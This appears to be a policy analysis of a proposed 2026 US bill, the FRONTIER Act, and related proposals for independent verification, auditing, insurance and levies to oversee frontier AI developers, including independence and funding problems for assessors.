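Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two checks. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an IVO. The auditor would check whether a company follows its safety framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and everything else the company does are good enough.

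"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the test the FDA applies to drugs, but it could permit very large risks. If a model brought benefits worth $500 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the test, read literally, would allow almost a 50% chance of catastrophe every year. No sensible IVO would accept that, but the benefit figures would come mostly from the developer, and a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify almost any risk. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, could fix this by also setting a maximum risk.

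An IVO would report at least every six months on problems such as model weights that are easy to steal. It would have to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften it first. The company would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The government would receive the opinion within 30 days of the company getting the report. Because AI services change often, the IVO would also have to report within a week if it learned that an earlier finding was wrong or out of date.

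Two other provisions address weaknesses seen in other industries. The government can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is a back-check, the part of the Gujarat reform that the state left out. The IVO's work must also cover models that a company uses only internally.

The independence requirements are the least finished part of the bill. To get a licence, an IVO must show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", disclose its funding sources and review its staff for conflicts of interest. But only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large developers, and an IVO that works mainly for them would get most of its income from the industry it is supposed to be independent of. The bill leaves this problem to the Commerce Department's rules, which could ban consulting and require cooling-off periods, or do very little.

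The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. L in the inequality for a false pass would therefore be mostly the IVO's licence and reputation. The case for immunity is reasonable, because a small organisation could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and perhaps nobody would take the job without protection. But a grossly careless IVO would owe the victims nothing, whereas TÜV Rheinland is still paying for failing to notice the industrial silicone in PIP's implants.

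An independent verification organisation (IVO) would lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. It may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, and the company might then miss the serious ones.

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Unlike a drug company, an AI company could release its product without prior approval,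 and the Secretary would have to justify stopping it.

The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to override. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin, although the federal audit would replace them. The IVO assessments could take longer to start, because companies would have a year to hire an IVO from the day the government first licensed one with room for a client. This timing avoids the European problem of requiring certificates that nobody is available to issue, but an administration that disliked the system could delay it by licensing nobody.

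### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published policy papers in June 2026 that supported outside assessment. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the two papers with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act. Fathom wants governments to adopt IVOs, so it is not neutral, but the differences it describes are real. In the table, CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

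| Law or proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who licenses the assessor | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | The state | The consumer protection department | The company gets no certificate to show a court. |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | An accredited private body | The state's attorney general | The company gets no shield against lawsuits. |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | CAISI | Attorneys general can ask a court to step in. |
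| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary can suspend the model. |
| Anthropic's framework | CAISI | A licensing system for evaluators | The government can block or deter release. |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI sets only the audit methods | No licence | The government can give advice. |

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its blueprint the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint would have each developer hire its own auditor. Anthropic's framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for a lenient evaluator.

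The gap between the papers matters most when a company and its assessor disagree. Suppose an assessor concludes that a new model would help a terrorist, but the company thinks the test was unrealistic. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company could release the model even if the government sided with the assessor. Anthropic's would let the government block the release. But an official with that power might also block a safe model out of excessive caution or to punish a company for its politics. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and court review are a fair compromise, and the bill is closer to Anthropic's position than the June draft was.

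Fathom has also moved away from a purely voluntary system. It now thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. This concession is significant because the FRONTIER Act would rely on competing IVOs for catastrophic risks. Fathom still welcomed the bill for licensing competing verifiers whose methods can improve.

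### Insurance instead of referees

LawAI objects that under these proposals, AI developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake.

If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the average loss is $100 million a year. An insurer that accepts too generous an assessment and charges only $20 million will lose $80 million a year on average. Insurers therefore have good reason to hire strict assessors, demand better safeguards and charge careless developers more. The developer still pays in the end, but the assessor now works for someone who loses money if the assessment is too favourable.

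Insurers may also take into account benefits that their customers ignore. Another LawAI post uses fire insurance as an example. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for their safety. A company that insures the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that helped all of them.

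Insurance could work well as a check on AI that causes ordinary harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for $110 million, claiming that false search results cost it customers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. From a few hundred such claims, insurers could learn which systems cause trouble. But several insurers are now pulling back. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes, and another insurer, Mosaic, said AI is too much of a "black box".

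CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the main problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way of checking such claims. So compulsory insurance would not remove the need for outside assessors, because insurers need them to set a sensible price.

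Rare catastrophes are much harder to insure. The insurer that charges $20 million in the example has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰). In that case, it would collect $200 million, win clients from more careful rivals and appear to be good at judging risk. Before 2008, AIG sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage securities. It had its own capital at risk, yet it misjudged the danger as badly as the rating agencies did. The US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it.

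An insurer also doesn't bear the full loss. A policy might pay at most $1 billion for a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of that catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save society $5 billion a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The insurer also pays only if a court holds the developer responsible, and responsibility may be hard to prove if a criminal used the model. If a disaster left nobody alive to make a claim, the insurer would pay nothing.

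US law requires the owner of each nuclear reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. After a serious accident, the owners of all the other reactors would have to contribute too, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any costs beyond that. For comparison, the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. Sharing the bill gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another, but the United States kept its nuclear inspectors rather than replacing them with insurers.

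Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan for AI, in which each developer would be partly liable for catastrophes that others cause. Developers might then insure one another, as many large US law firms do, and share safety technology. For this to work, each developer would need to know what its competitors were doing, which they would not want to reveal. The group could hire a common assessor to review every member and keep the details from the others. The assessor would have no single client to please, although the developers might jointly prefer a lenient one.

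If private insurers refuse to cover catastrophes, a law requiring AI developers to have that cover would in effect ban development unless the government sold the insurance. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. Computing power is easy to measure, but the fee would do little to reward safeguards, because two developers who used the same amount would pay the same even if one took far more care. To charge the careful developer less, the government would need someone to verify that it took more care.

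### Other ways to pay

A levy is probably the simplest way to pay assessors without letting companies choose them. Illinois already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering SB 315. If the legislature added the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors, developers would pay about the same total but no longer influence who gets the work. If continuous assessment cost $5 million a year per company, that would be about 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company classed as very large under the FRONTIER Act.

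Anthropic's proposed pooled funding would be similar, but if the developers sat on the pool's board, they could cut off a strict assessor's funding by giving its grants to someone else. A funding formula fixed in law would prevent this better than a promise to be fair.

A regulator could also assign the assessor, as the Gujarat trial did. Random assignment would be difficult in AI, where only two or three organisations may be able to examine a particular risk. The regulator could instead assign an assessor for three years and let the company object only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest. It should not offer the company a choice of two, since in Chile a single competitor was enough to produce most of the leniency.

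None of this guarantees careful work, so Brundage and colleagues' idea of an "auditor of auditors" would be useful whoever pays. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to an under secretary in the Commerce Department, who could license IVOs, read their working papers and order back-checks. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, so the system would be exposed to one politician's view of AI. A separate board with fixed terms and funding from its own levy would be harder to capture, though the recent history of the PCAOB suggests that a determined administration can change a board too. The Act would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

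### Political objections

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed legislation that included external testing, as well as evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The complaint is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them.

This does happen in other industries, and the cost of the EU's device rules falls hardest on small manufacturers. But the proposals for AI mostly exempt small companies. A start-up would have to spend $1 billion on AI before the FRONTIER Act's audit applied to it, and $10 billion before it needed an IVO. The objection about capture also applies to the alternative, because a company that tests itself or chooses its own assessor has more control over the verdict than one whose assessor the government assigns. And since Trump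 signed an accord that calls for external auditors, the administration seems to object more to compulsory assessment than to outside assessment itself.

Another objection is that many assessors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has warned about AI catastrophes for years. Some of its members helped found or fund both AI companies and the organisations that assess them. Critics fear that such assessors will exaggerate the danger or go easy on friends at Anthropic.

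It would be hard for one assessor to do both of these to the same company, and METR's mix of reassuring conclusions and sharp criticism doesn't fit either very well. The worry about shared blind spots is more serious. A government should not test assessors' beliefs before licensing them, but it can make them disclose their donors and personal ties, and order a second opinion from people with a different background, such as security engineers or accountants. If those people repeat a test and get the same answer, the first team's beliefs matter much less.

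TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety, CNHI reports. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act than against Illinois's SB 315. An auditor under SB 315 mostly compares what a company did with what it said it would do. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest experts could easily disagree about that. The government could narrow the disagreement by publishing required tests for risks people know how to measure, and by making IVOs state how uncertain they are about the rest.

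The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. AI companies pay very well, and a strict ban on assessing a former employer would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. But the number of assessors need not be enormous. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and if eight very large developers each needed a permanent team of 15, that would take 120 people. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work, so a small biology laboratory could test for one kind of danger without becoming an IVO.

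A two-year wait before assessing a former employer would be a reasonable start, and assessors should have to sell any shares they hold in AI companies. Someone who left OpenAI last month could still assess Google, but an assessor who hopes for a well-paid job at either company has a conflict of interest that a list of their shareholdings won't show.
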